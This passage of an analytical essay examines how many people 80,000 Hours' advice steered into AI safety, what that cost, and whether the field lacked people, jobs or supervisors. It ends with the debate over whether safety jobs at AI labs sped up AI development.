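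The smaller changes are harder to interpret. The staff looked at a random sample of 30 changes rated 1 from 2016 and found two people who planned a PhD in economics or machine learning. If the same proportion held for all 653 such changes that year, about 44 people would have planned one. Because the sample was so small, the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to 140, and these figures include economics PhDs as well as machine learning ones.

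### The pipeline of 50

In December 2016, 80,000 Hours (2016) analysed whether it had justified its costs, and one section heading described a "pipeline of 50 people" for technical AI safety research. Through the career review, which had over 8,000 views, and the workshops, which more than 2,000 people had attended, staff had found 60 people who had relevant expertise and seemed serious about AI safety, one sign of which was having read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The 50 or so who looked most promising then received individual advice from Peter McIntyre, the head of coaching, or David Krueger.

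The analysis shows what the original 60 were doing at the time.

| Situation in December 2016 | People |
|---|---|
| Working as a software engineer | 21 |
| Applying to graduate school | 14 |
| Taking a master's degree | 13 |
| Taking an undergraduate degree | 12 |
| Working as a data scientist | 6 |
| Taking a PhD | 3 |

The numbers add up to 69 because some people were in two groups. Almost all of the 60 were still at the start of the route, and only three had begun a doctorate. One person from the pipeline had taken a job at a leading AI organisation and told the staff that they would not have applied without encouragement. The staff expected many of the others to end up in policy, earning to give or building the field.

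Of the 60, 46 had reported a plan change. According to the 2016 review, these 46 had studied a relevant technical subject, were concerned about existential risks, wanted to work on AI safety and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. There were only a handful of large changes in AI in the same two years, which means that the staff gave most of the 46 a low rating. Those people had not yet done much to enter the field.

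The published figures do not support reading the 50 people counted in 2016 and the 15 counted in 2017 as consecutive stages, with about a third of the pipeline reaching graduate school within a year. Up to 16 of the 60 were already taking a master's or a PhD in December 2016, and the staff did not say how many of the 15 came from the earlier group. The two counts also had different rules, since the 60 included people who did not credit 80,000 Hours with their choice.

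Outside the pipeline, the staff claimed some credit for a researcher at DeepMind who, they said, would not otherwise have focused on AI risk. DeepMind's safety team was tiny at the time, so even one person mattered. The analysis does not name the researcher or describe their work.

### What a typical recruit did

More than half of the technical safety changes in 2017 followed a similar course. A quantitative graduate loosely involved in effective altruism read the material on AI safety, found that it gave more concrete next steps than anything else available, and applied for coaching. The adviser compared AI safety with the graduate's other options, sent them further reading, such as Leike's syllabus, and introduced them to a mentor.

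Chris Cundy studied physics at Cambridge and planned a PhD in the subject. He became involved in the 80,000 Hours student group there and spent a lot of time with its leader, Adam Gleave, who was taking a master's in computer science and had also been influenced by the charity. By December 2016, Cundy had led the group himself and was taking a master's in machine learning, with a PhD to follow.

By the end of 2018, Zac Kenton had gone further and become a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford. He found effective altruism through the career guide while doing a PhD in theoretical physics at Queen Mary University of London. After his PhD he worked as a data scientist at a company where some colleagues also cared about AI safety. An adviser put him in touch with researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. Kenton did not need a second doctorate, which may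 explain why he reached a research post so much sooner than the student in Batty's plan could have.

These case studies are useful because they show each step, and readers can check some of the details. They are a poor guide to how often things went well, because the staff chose them from the highest-rated changes and needed permission from the people concerned.

### From visitors to career changes

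The 2017 review followed one month's visitors through each stage. The last two rows are forecasts, and their percentages are shares of the people who received coaching.

| September 2017 | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the website | 162,640 | |
| Spent at least five minutes on a career review or problem profile | 3,042 | 2% |
| Applied for coaching | 225 | 7% |
| Rated tier 1 | 43 | 19% |
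| Received coaching | 41 | 95% |
| Expected to make a large change within 6 months | 4.1 | 10% |
| Expected to make a large change within 18 months | 8 | 20% |

About one visitor in 20,000 was therefore likely to make a large change within 18 months. The staff based the six-month figure on recent experience and called the 18-month figure a rough estimate. They recorded seven large changes that September, but most came from coaching in earlier months.

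The organisation spent $65,000 that month, or about $8,100 for each of the eight large changes. The staff of 80,000 Hours thought this estimate was too high, because some people would take longer than 18 months to change career and part of the money paid for things that would bring results later. They also calculated a cost that included the value of other work they could have done, which came to $42,000 for each large change. Most of the increase came from the very large sums that other organisations in the movement said they would pay to keep their own staff.

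In 2017, 80,000 Hours spent $767,347 and recorded 50 changes with a rating of 10, or about $15,000 each. In 2018 it spent $1.4 million and recorded 38, or about $37,000 each. The 2018 figure falls to $29,000 if the ten changes rated 100 are included. Neither calculation is quite fair, since each year's changes came largely from earlier work and the organisation was spending more in order to grow. Still, even without counting the value of staff time, the cost per change in 2018 was several times what the September forecast implied.

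None of these costs is specific to AI, but one or two excellent candidates a month came through the AI problem profile. If a fifth of them made a large change, the page would have led to between two and five such changes a year. Other applicants interested in AI came by other routes. Of 274 tier 1 applicants in 2017, just under half had responded to an appeal on the website, and 23 per cent came through the movement's conferences. These numbers make a total of about 15 graduate students by the end of that year plausible.

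### How many would have gone anyway

Some of the 15 would have gone into AI safety without help from 80,000 Hours, or would have made an equally good move a little later. The staff discounted for this by amounts ranging from 20 per cent or less to 80 per cent or more.

The advice produced the equivalent of three extra people if all 15 deserved the 80 per cent cut, and 12 if they all deserved the 20 per cent cut. The true figure is probably in between, since the cases differed. Either number would have been noticeable in a field of fewer than 100 people if all of them had stayed. This discount applies to the number of people but not to the yearly totals of rated-10 changes, because the staff had already taken it into account in the ratings.

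The effect of the advice depends greatly on whether it changed a whole career or only brought a decision forward. In the 2017 review, the staff allowed 30 working years for each person, so 15 new researchers would provide 450 years of work. A more cautious estimate assumed that they had only sped up each change by two years, which would reduce the total to 30 years. Michael Page, a lawyer who later became a policy adviser at OpenAI, estimated that he had moved out of earning to give two years earlier because of 80,000 Hours. The effect could be larger for students choosing their first career, because a different PhD might have taken them into another field permanently.

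Credit for career changes was hard to divide because people usually had several influences. Frances Ding, who had intended to go to medical school, first heard of effective altruism at a Harvard student event in 2014. She later read the 80,000 Hours articles on AI safety and received coaching at a conference in Boston, while her professors and the Harvard group reassured her that the career was realistic. By the end of 2016 she had an offer from a machine learning course at Cambridge. She said 80,000 Hours had been pivotal, and its staff thought she would probably not have chosen AI safety without it, but the Harvard group might reasonably have claimed some credit too.

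The staff knew that their method handled such cases badly, and the 2018 appendix included an imaginary example in which one group spends 49 hours helping someone change career and another spends one hour. If the person needed both groups, each can claim the whole change, but if either group's help would have been enough, neither can claim any of it. A donor who added up the claims of every organisation in the movement might therefore count the same researcher several times, or miss a researcher whom two organisations had each done enough to recruit. The staff had considered other ways of sharing credit and found serious drawbacks in all of them.

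People were also poor judges of what they would have done without the advice. Cullen, the law student who moved into AI policy, put his chance of doing so without 80,000 Hours at under 5 per cent. The staff thought this was probably too low, even though a low figure made their advice look more influential. Grateful clients may exaggerate the influence of advice, but people may also understate it because they forget the article that first gave them an idea or dislike admitting that anyone influenced them.

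In 2016 the staff asked 20 of the largest donors who had changed their plans what percentage of their giving they credited to 80,000 Hours, and 15 replied. They credited it with 29 per cent of the money they had already given and 48 per cent of what they expected to give over the next three years. If the same percentages applied to the 15 graduate students, the advice would have added four to seven students. This is only a rough indication, because donors and students are different groups, but it is in line with the range of three to 12.

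### Surveys of the wider movement

Surveys of effective altruists provide evidence that does not depend on the staff's own ratings. In the 2017 Effective Altruism Survey, 94 respondents (7.2 per cent) had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, which was also the third most common way people had become involved, after GiveWell and "books or blogs". In a poll of the movement's Facebook group, 13 per cent had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours. Among people who joined in 2018, the figure was 25 per cent, which suggests that the organisation's influence on newcomers was growing quickly.

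These surveys support the claim that 80,000 Hours reached many people, but they provide little evidence about AI safety. They covered the whole effective altruism movement, in which 80,000 Hours staff thought several thousand people were seriously involved, far more than worked on AI safety. A respondent could have heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours and then donated to malaria charities. Someone already in the movement could have taken a machine learning PhD because of the career review, but would not be counted among the people 80,000 Hours had introduced to it.

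A smaller survey better shows how misleading self-reported influence can be. The staff questioned people who had made a rated-1 plan change in 2017. Of these, 148 said they were actively involved in effective altruism, and 70 of them answered a question about why.

| Role of 80,000 Hours in joining the movement | People |
|---|---|
| The main reason | 13 |
| Made it more likely, but was not the main reason | 25 |
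| No role | 32 |

Everyone in this group had credited 80,000 Hours with a change of career plan, yet almost half said it had played no part in their joining the effective altruism movement. They were most likely already involved when they read its advice. The same was true of many people who made larger changes of plan. Of the 51 in 2017 and 2018 who said how they had first found 80,000 Hours, 18 had found it through the effective altruism community, so they were already in contact with people who might have directed them to AI safety.

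### The missing comparison

The obvious way to measure the effect of the advice would have been to follow similar people who did not receive it. 80,000 Hours had such people among its rejected applicants and on its waiting list. In September 2017, it turned down more than 180 of its 225 applicants, and those who narrowly missed the tier 1 cut must have been similar to those who narrowly made it. In 2018, it had to close applications because of demand. About 3,800 people joined a waiting list, 217 received advice, and over 1,000 were still waiting in December.

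The staff could have checked two years later how many people in each group were studying machine learning or working on AI safety. They could have found much of this in public profiles, without surveying anyone. If 20 per cent of advised people and 10 per cent of the others had done so, a comparison of 200 people from each group would have had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A smaller effect would have needed more people. The comparison would have measured only the effect of the personal advice, since both groups had read the website.

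The staff relied on what their clients told them and on their own judgement of each case. They acknowledged in the 2018 review that their programmes could easily be much less cost-effective than they believed. They had recently found more faults in their estimates and planned to correct some of them in 2019.

Training programmes for AI safety have mostly repeated the omission. In 2026 a specialist in evaluation audited 17 of them, including well-known fellowships and introductory courses, and found that none had published a comparison group, a randomised trial or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave response rates for the surveys behind their claims, and only one had published the full cost of each result. 80,000 Hours had published more than that by 2017, including its costs, many of its response numbers and several warnings about its own figures. It was unusually open for an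 organisation of its kind, but it had no control group.

The auditor proposed comparing people whom a programme had narrowly accepted with those it had narrowly rejected. Someone who had worked on one of the programmes objected that the best few participants produce most of the benefit, and that comparing borderline applicants would reveal nothing about them. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to enter the field without help. Both points apply to 80,000 Hours, whose staff believed that most of their impact came from a small number of people. In 2017 they attributed 36 per cent of their total historical value to one person, and the top of their range for that person's value was over 80 times the bottom.

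A study of applicants would also miss whether a recruit took a job that an equally good person would have filled, in which case the field gained nothing. 80,000 Hours has reported 15 cases in which it found a candidate the employer was not otherwise considering, which is better evidence of a gain than a placement alone. Good machine learning departments had more qualified applicants than places, so a graduate student who followed the advice probably took a place from someone else. The gain for safety came from what the student chose to study, and by the end of 2017 only four of the 15 or so students had published or were writing a paper on safety.

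### People the counts missed

The true number could be higher than 15, because the staff could count only people who filled in a survey or spoke to them, and many readers did neither. The German master's student who decided not to ask for advice might never have appeared in the records. There is no good way to estimate how many others were missed. The website had over a million visitors a year, so even a very small proportion of them would have outnumbered the people in the pipeline.

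Engineers are even harder to count. Neither the 2016 breakdown of large changes nor the account of the 2017 changes has a separate category for people who took engineering jobs at AI laboratories. The 21 software engineers in the pipeline were mostly people who might move into AI safety later. The interview with Ziegler and Olsson came out in November 2018, the last month covered by that year's figures, and if its listeners took the usual two years to act, most of the results would have appeared around 2020. The evidence for the job board is slightly clearer. In 2017 the staff knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it, but a year later they had recorded several placements, including at least one at DeepMind.

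The 2018 figures also came too early to show whether people succeeded. An American student who began a PhD in 2016 would have been in their third year, and someone who followed Leike's advice to start with ordinary machine learning might not yet have worked on safety. By then the staff had downgraded nine of the 133 changes they had ever rated 10, usually a sign that something had gone less well than they had hoped. They had also begun recording cases in which they had made matters worse, and had found five. Both numbers are probably too low, because they depended on people reporting disappointing news to an organisation that had tried to help them.

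## Whether the field lacked people or lacked jobs

A doctorate or a few months of retraining helped AI safety only if someone then hired the person. 80,000 Hours described the field as short of people, and many readers took this to mean that good applicants would find work. From early 2019, some of these readers said publicly that they had not found any.

### The claim and the surveys behind it

In its November 2015 article on talent gaps, 80,000 Hours gave AI safety as an example of a cause that needed people more than money. Donors were ready to give more but thought there were too few suitable people to fund. By December 2017, 80,000 Hours was calling the whole effective altruism community "more skill-constrained than funding constrained".

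Its main evidence was a survey of about 30 community leaders that it ran that year with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The leaders' organisations valued three extra years of a senior hire's work at $3.6 million and of a junior hire's at $1.2 million. The two charities repeated the survey in 2018 and 2019. The blogger agent18, a reader of 80,000 Hours since 2017, compared the results in *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained* (2020).

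In 2019 the leaders reported a moderate shortage of talent, which they scored at 3 out of 5, and a smaller shortage of money, which they scored at 1. A talent score of 5 meant an organisation could not get any of the people it needed, while a score of 1 meant it could hire many outstanding candidates if it chose to, or if it had the money or the capacity to absorb them.

They also named the skills they would need most over the next five years, both in their own organisations and in the movement as a whole. The table gives each skill's rank, with a dash where it fell outside the top seven.

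| Skill | 2017, own | 2017, movement | 2018, own | 2018, movement | 2019, own | 2019, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning or AI | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| General research | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 | – |
| Operations | 5 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Management | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Government and policy | – | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 |

Machine learning always appeared in the survey results but never ranked first, partly because of who answered. Agent18 listed 37 responses in 2018, including one each from DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and CHAI. Most of the others came from charities, funders and research institutes that had little use for a machine learning engineer. The surveys are reasonable evidence about the movement's own organisations, but provide little evidence about the laboratories where 80,000 Hours was sending its technical readers.

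### What the dollar values measured

The $3.6 million figure measured how much leaders would give up to keep someone they had already hired, who had passed their tests and learned the job. It did not measure how many more people they wanted, or what they would pay for the next applicant. A small institute could value its only senior researcher at $3.6 million and still have no vacancies, because it had nobody to supervise a newcomer or no clear project to offer.

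The difference a new person makes also depends on who would have taken the job otherwise. Agent18 gave the example of a junior researcher at GiveWell who influences $2.4 million of donations. If GiveWell could find nobody else, the researcher could take credit for the whole sum. If the researcher was only 10 per cent better than the runner-up, the difference would be about $244,000.

The same reasoning applies to the survey. The table shows how much a hire adds over three years, depending on how good the runner-up is.

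| Value of the runner-up | Senior hire adds | Junior hire adds |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable runner-up | $3.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Half as valuable | $1.8 million | $600,000 |
| 90 per cent as valuable | $360,000 | $120,000 |

In the last row, the junior hire adds $40,000 a year. A machine learning engineer on the $150,000 median salary in Batty's PhD review could have matched that by donating about a quarter of their pay. Few engineers could have donated close to the amount in the first row.

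The argument for taking a job instead of donating therefore depended on the gap between the best candidate and the second best. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says this gap is often large. Some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but few have what the employer wants, and those few tend to receive several offers. Agent18's 10 per cent was only an illustration, and neither side had measured the gap.

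A reviewer whose comments agent18 printed below the essay raised the economist's objection that a shortage exists only at a given price. Plenty of well-published researchers in other subjects earned less than six figures, so an organisation that badly needed people could have offered them more. If it could not afford to, it was short of money. This is a good objection to the general claim, and 80,000 Hours listed "not increasing salaries earlier" among its mistakes in 2017. It is less convincing where the job required years of training, or a concern for AI safety that a higher salary would not produce.

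### Twenty applications and no offer

In February 2019 a pseudonymous writer posted *After one year of applying for EA jobs* on the movement's forum. According to agent18, it was the forum's most highly rated post by the following year. The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. Over 12 months they applied for 20 positions, all in longtermist work (which aims to benefit distant generations), movement-building or grant-making, and received no offers.

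The post listed how far each application got and how many hours it took. These are some of the longer ones, with one related to AI.

| Position | Outcome | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research scholar, Future of Humanity Institute | Rejected after second work test | 50 |
| Biosecurity grant, Open Philanthropy | No grant | 40 |
| Chief of staff to William MacAskill | No offer after two-day trial | 32 |
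| Head of research operations, Global Priorities Institute | No offer after trial | 32 |
| Research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Rejected after work test | 22 |
| Project manager, AI governance group at the Future of Humanity Institute | No offer after final interview | 10 |

The 20 applications took just under 300 hours, or seven to eight weeks of full-time work, and four of the employers paid for some of this time. The writer guessed that finding vacancies and checking visa rules would double the total. Fifteen of the applications ended in rejection. The writer dropped three others, one employer decided to hire nobody and another never replied.

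The writer felt the message had been that the movement badly needed people, but only capable people, "Not you." They admitted that nobody had literally said this. In the comments, they said they had read most of 80,000 Hours' advice, attended several conferences and come away thinking that a job would be easy to get. They accepted some of the blame. They had also considered a master's degree in machine learning, but that meant years of preparation, while a job at a well-known organisation felt like having arrived. For this reader, talk of a talent gap had made the technical training that 80,000 Hours recommended seem less attractive.

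Other people replied with their own figures. A recent graduate of a leading university had made more than 20 unsuccessful applications in seven months, which they said had worsened their depression and anxiety. Another commenter had spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests over five months in 2018 before joining the Centre for Effective Altruism. They had also been offered a communications job at CHAI, and thought very few people had applied for it. A third pointed out that scientists looking for a professorship often apply for 50 or more posts, so long runs of rejection are not unique to effective altruism.

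The most informative reply came from the person who had managed Open Philanthropy's recruitment of research analysts in 2018. He said that the foundation, which had plenty of money, had turned down many people with impressive records and had little ability to use the strong supply of talent. He still urged people to apply, because some recent hires would not have done so without encouragement. For those who did not get in, he suggested training in machine learning or cybersecurity, among other options.

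Some people could also afford to apply more easily than others. One commenter, who later got a place at the Future of Humanity Institute, said they could afford the search only because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents. Partly for this reason, Open Philanthropy paid applicants for its longer tests. Another applicant received $1,100 for about 20 hours of work.

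### Were machine learning jobs different?

None of the writer's 20 applications was for a machine learning job. The closest were the project management job in the table and a job running operations at Ought, which the writer stopped pursuing because of visa problems. The post is good evidence that generalist jobs at effective altruist organisations were very competitive, but weak evidence about research and engineering jobs in AI safety, which required skills that most of the movement's members did not have.

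The closest case in the replies was the commenter with the savings, who had also applied to OpenAI's Fellows programme. They spent five hours on the application and another 175 studying machine learning. After more than six months, OpenAI rejected them and encouraged them to apply again within a year. One rejection is not enough to tell how selective the programme was, and no laboratory appears to have published acceptance rates for its safety jobs or fellowships in 2018 or 2019.

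Comments from employers and engineers at the time mostly suggested a shortage of people. Leike could not find enough people for his team at DeepMind, and Olsson's guide listed three organisations that would take engineers with no machine learning experience. But Leike and the organisations in the guide were recruiting, so they gained from having more applicants whether or not most of them succeeded.

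There were certainly few jobs. If the field had 30 to 50 people in 2015 and about 1,100 in 2025, it grew by roughly 36 to 43 per cent a year. At that rate, a field of 100 people would add about 40 jobs a year, including those in policy and management. 80,000 Hours alone had found 60 serious candidates for technical work by the end of 2016. Most of them might have had no realistic chance of a job that year, and an opening might still have gone unfilled because none of the 60 was ready for it.

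Many of the people the advice influenced had not yet started looking for jobs. In its 2017 review, 80,000 Hours estimated that 30 per cent of that year's large career changes had not reached a first milestone, and that most of the people in this group were still waiting to hear from graduate programmes. Another 30 per cent were in graduate school or otherwise building up their skills or savings. Those aiming for technical research would need jobs in the early 2020s. By then there were more organisations and more vacancies, so we can infer little about how they fared from the frustrations of 2018.

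### Checking the claim against employers

Agent18 tried to find out whether particular organisations were short of staff. The test was whether an organisation that was actively hiring had failed to find skilled people. The examples included these:

| Organisation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2018 | More than 100 strong applications, 59 interviews, 17 trial offers, 5 hires |
| Effective Altruism Foundation, November 2018 | 66 applications in two weeks, 10 interviews, 4 trial offers, 2 hires |
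| Charity Entrepreneurship | About 2,000 applications for 15 to 20 places, up from 140 a year earlier |

Peter Hurford, a co-founder of Rethink Charity, said that he had no trouble finding junior staff and was turning away strong senior applicants. Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save said that his charity needed money to hire staff more than it needed candidates. Agent18 concluded that, contrary to the surveys, several organisations were not short of talent.

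Agent18, who wrote the essay, had spent months looking for jobs that would build career capital, had then taken a year-long online course in data science, and was about to start studying statistics in the hope of becoming a researcher at one of these organisations. 80,000 Hours had rejected agent18's application for coaching.

The essay is a weak test of the claim about AI safety because Agent18 listed machine learning among the supposedly scarce skills but did not examine any employer hiring for it. Counting strong applications also doesn't show how many of the applicants could have done the job. Open Philanthropy gave trials to 17 people and hired five, which could mean that it turned away 12 good candidates or that it found only five who were good enough. Agent18 later added a note saying that the essay had failed to define its central term, and the reviewer agreed. The reviewer advised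 separating claims about rejection rates, which have numbers, from claims about what leaders say in surveys.

Even so, the cases refute the claim as readers had understood it, that the movement's organisations could not find people. Agent18's account of the Future of Humanity Institute also helps explain how a real shortage could produce so few jobs. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who worked on recruitment there, wrote that the study of AI strategy was held up by a lack of "disentanglement research", turning large, vague questions into ones that other people can work on. He wrote that the few people who could do this would find jobs, but that until they had made progress, even extremely talented people would have little to do and the institute could not absorb many of them.

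### A shortage of judges and supervisors

Some people thought the phrase "talent constrained" was a mistake. In a comment that agent18 quoted, a forum user named Joel observed that nobody would call an organisation short of funds if it could not use more money. If organisations could not use the good people already available, he suggested, they had a "hiring bottleneck" or lacked organisational capacity. In March 2019, two weeks after the applicant's post, another user expressed a related view in the title of a post, *EA is vetting-constrained*.

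Judging candidates was hard, especially in a new field. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a later post by a researcher who had moved from CHAI to Redwood Research, argues that interviews, work trials and senior people's first impressions are all unreliable, even when everyone acts in good faith. The researcher had taken leave from CHAI after depression and knew several other safety researchers with similar histories, so a few bad assessments did not rule out a career in the field.

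When a senior researcher revisited his ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, the average had barely changed, but individual ratings had typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. He had first rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". An employer choosing between applicants who seemed about equally good was therefore partly guessing. This makes it less likely that the person hired was usually far better than the runner-up, though the very best candidates may still have stood out.

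A shortage of supervisors also limited hiring. MATS, a fellowship that places new researchers with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at the end of 2025. It concluded that AI safety organisations lacked senior researchers more than junior ones. Each senior person could guide only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell, so even organisations with money to hire took only people who could work almost alone. They relied heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, because a bad hire would waste scarce supervision.

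MATS described its findings as impressions from interviews, and it has an interest in showing that the field needs programmes like its own. But its explanation fits Open Philanthropy's experience in 2018, and it accounts for how the field can be desperate for experienced researchers and still have no room for newcomers. Turning newcomers away then leaves the field with fewer experienced researchers a few years later.

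### How 80,000 Hours replied

80,000 Hours had begun to correct the impression before the applicant posted. In November 2018 it published an article urging people to think twice before talking about talent gaps. Its staff wrote that the most pressing problems were short of people with particular, fairly narrow skills, rather than of talent in general. They suggested that readers look for the specific bottleneck in a field and ask whether they could help with it. They thought people whose skills did not match could reasonably build career capital or earn to give.

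This version of the claim was much better, and most of agent18's examples did not contradict it. It came too late to help someone who had spent 2018 applying for jobs. Agent18 also found it hard to use, because articles and surveys still listed researchers, managers, operations staff and policy specialists as scarce, which left out few kinds of work.

In April 2019 Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours posted an article on the forum, *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours' research that might help with job-search frustrations*. In March 2018 the staff had published an article calling operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in the movement. Around the time of Koehler's post, they added a note that the 2018 article was somewhat out of date because the job market had changed. The shortage of generalists had apparently eased within about a year of that article, during which the Centre for Effective Altruism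 had run an event for people interested in operations jobs. The supply of machine learning researchers could not adjust as fast, because a reader who answered a similar appeal by starting a PhD would not finish for four to six years.

The complaints should not have surprised the staff, whose 2017 review had raised the risk of pushing people into overly competitive careers. But they put that warning in a long document written mainly for donors, while the headline about talent gaps reached a much wider audience. They could have told readers how many people had applied for recent vacancies. The 2019 post asked employers to do that, and to say in advance how long hiring would take.

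### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The complaint has continued even though the field is no longer small. In a recent forum discussion, a reader asked how a problem could be neglected when every vacancy on the 80,000 Hours job board seemed to draw hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials. The reader wrote that if the organisations had money and the problem was urgent, they should create more jobs and train people, as technology companies had done during the pandemic. The manager of the job board replied that many applicants with good credentials lacked the required skills or background knowledge, and that organisations often could not manage more staff. Another reader compared this to a restaurant that advertises a dish all over the city and runs out after 50 customers.

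Fellowships have become the usual way into technical safety research, and they now train far more people than the field could employ in the 2010s. In April 2026 a field-building specialist reviewed about three years of hiring posts and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would finish research programmes that year. Many of the programmes accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. At its usual rate of growth, the field would add 400 to 500 jobs a year. MATS says that 80 per cent of its earlier alumni went on to work in AI safety. If 80 per cent of all the 2026 fellows sought such work, there would be 1,600 to 2,000 of them, or about four for each new job.

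That ratio is rough, because the estimate comes partly from the reviewer's unpublished research and some people may attend more than one programme. Others will return to a degree or take a job in an ordinary company. The MATS figure is probably too high for less prestigious programmes, as the reviewer warned. But even half the fellows would outnumber the new jobs.

The better programmes lead to jobs. Anthropic reports that more than 35 per cent of its past fellows joined the company full time to work on AI safety. Figures like this cover only people who won a place, and applicants need to know their chances before that. If Anthropic accepted 3 per cent of applicants, as many programmes do, about one applicant in 100 would get a job there this way.

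The shortage looks different for other kinds of work. The review from April 2026 found that organisations struggled to hire senior operations staff, research managers and grant-makers, of whom there were only a few dozen worldwide. One count found about seven fellowships for non-research roles, with around 300 fellows a year. Vacancies for generalists still attracted many applicants, including 670 for a single job at one organisation. Some recruiters said almost nobody met their standard, while one regularly found at least 20 people in a round who seemed qualified to go further.

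Experienced people from other fields also have trouble. Interviewers spoke to 18 professionals trying to move into AI safety, who had worked for about 15 years on average. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The interviewers calculated that if 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours in total. Seven years after the German applicant asked employers to be more open about the odds, people who will not get the job still put in most of the effort of applying.

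Automation makes junior jobs less secure for people choosing between the routes that 80,000 Hours described in 2018. The organisations MATS interviewed expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical work, and more people who could choose good research questions and check the output of AI systems. Experienced engineers already got more out of coding tools than beginners, who tended to accept bad code. Beginners would still have to learn that judgement, but employers now have less reason to pay them while they do.

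### Data that would settle it

Employers hold most of the evidence. The specialist who audited the training programmes in 2026 suggested measuring how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them and how many people apply for each hire, and asking managers why searches failed. The table adds other measurements and lists what each explanation predicts.

| Measurement | Too few suitable people | Too few jobs | Too few supervisors |
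|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who meet the standard, per vacancy | Less than one | Many | Many for junior jobs, few for senior ones |
| Time to fill a vacancy | Long | Short | Short for junior jobs, long for senior ones |
| Gap between the hire and the runner-up | Large | Small | Small for junior jobs |
| Effect of a larger budget | Few extra hires unless higher pay attracts new applicants | More hires | Few extra hires until senior people join |

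The gap between the hire and the runner-up matters most to someone deciding whether to apply, but it is the hardest to measure. Interview scores are too unreliable to show it. Researchers could measure it better by following runners-up for several years and comparing their research, or their progress in similar jobs, with that of the people who beat them. They would have to do this separately for scientists, engineers, operations staff and policy specialists, since a single average would hide the differences that caused much of the argument.

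Hiring records from 2018 could still show whether the field lacked people or jobs. DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Ought were all hiring for the technical jobs in Olsson's guide, and each must have known how many people applied, how many passed its tests and how long the posts stayed unfilled.

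## Whether lab jobs served safety or sped up AI

Most of the teams in Olsson's 2018 guide belonged to companies trying to make AI more powerful. Someone who joined OpenAI, DeepMind or Google Brain to work on safety was also helping a company build the technology that worried them. 80,000 Hours thought this was worth it for suitable people, but its critics have become steadily more certain that it was not.

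### The case for the labs

The labs had safety jobs to fill, as Leike's appeal for applicants showed, and they had the equipment. Ziegler's work on language models required repeated training and many human comparisons, which a university group would have struggled to pay for. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) still gives access to resources as a reason to consider a lab, since people inside may have stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators than elsewhere.

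The other argument was about influence. On the podcast in 2019, Wiblin said the idea had been around for years that it would be good, in some way nobody could yet predict, to have people who worried about the long term doing cutting-edge research and present when companies made decisions. He added that people had gone back and forth on how useful this would be. The argument is hard to test because it relies on unpredictable benefits, and Olsson had already told listeners that caring about safety was not a plan.

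### Kohli and Christiano

Earlier in 2019 the podcast had interviewed Pushmeet Kohli, who worked on the robustness and reliability of AI at DeepMind. A few weeks later Wiblin asked Paul Christiano of OpenAI about Kohli's views. *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduced that part of the conversation on the forum LessWrong.

As Wiblin summarised him, Kohli thought that getting a system to do what people want is a problem throughout machine learning, so everyone in the field has to deal with it, and that a more reliable algorithm is also a more capable one. He compared instructing a machine to making yourself understood by another person, only harder, and expected researchers to fix the problems gradually as the systems became more influential. On this view, people who wanted AI to go well did not need to worry much about whether their job was specifically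 about safety. Christiano had only skimmed the transcript, so the exchange is a better guide to Christiano's opinions than to Kohli's.

Christiano agreed that safety and capability were closely linked, and he thought people would more likely than not find a good solution, but he disagreed about jobs. He distinguished work that mainly changes when AI systems become able to do things from work that changes how well the whole process turns out. If every kind of AI research grew by the same proportion, everything would happen sooner, so he argued that the average AI job contributes "almost by definition zero" to making the outcome better. Someone who improves an ordinary product helps solve some of the problems but also brings them closer, which he called "roughly a wash".

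Christiano also argued that companies would not solve the most important problem in the normal course of business. Companies have every reason to fix a system that misunderstands its instructions, because customers have little use for it. He was more worried about a system that understands perfectly well what people want but is not trying to help them get it. A company might be able to sell its products for years without addressing that problem, so he thought people who cared about the long term should choose problems that companies would neglect. He liked much of what Kohli's group did, including adversarial training, in which an opponent searches for situations where a system might fail disastrously so that researchers can train the system to avoid those failures.

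Wiblin then suggested that someone with a machine learning PhD who could not get a safety job should probably take a job that simply advanced AI, learn as much as possible and move to safety later. Christiano was somewhat hesitant about this kind of advice but thought it was roughly right. He said he would accept having twice as many people in machine learning if half of them really cared about humanity's long-term future, even though this would leave less time to work on safety. He would have preferred the newcomers to go straight into thinking about long-term problems.

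The plan depends on people making the later move. Wiblin called this "a bit of a trap", because people tend to stay where they are and convince themselves that their work is useful. He also wondered whether the recruits would remain unusual, since everyone in machine learning might share their concerns in 10 or 20 years. Christiano replied that researchers' beliefs about AI were changing faster than their values, so the field would still have a different outlook if everyone who cared about the long term avoided it.

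Rob Bensinger, whose views were much closer to Christiano's than to Kohli's, would have regarded a general acceleration of AI as bad news. He suggested that people give some weight to the minimal rule that they, at least, will not destroy the world by their own hands. When Rohin Shah asked if this was an argument against taking a job that advanced AI, Bensinger said no. He called it one reasonable consideration among many and said he did not know how to turn it into advice for everyone.

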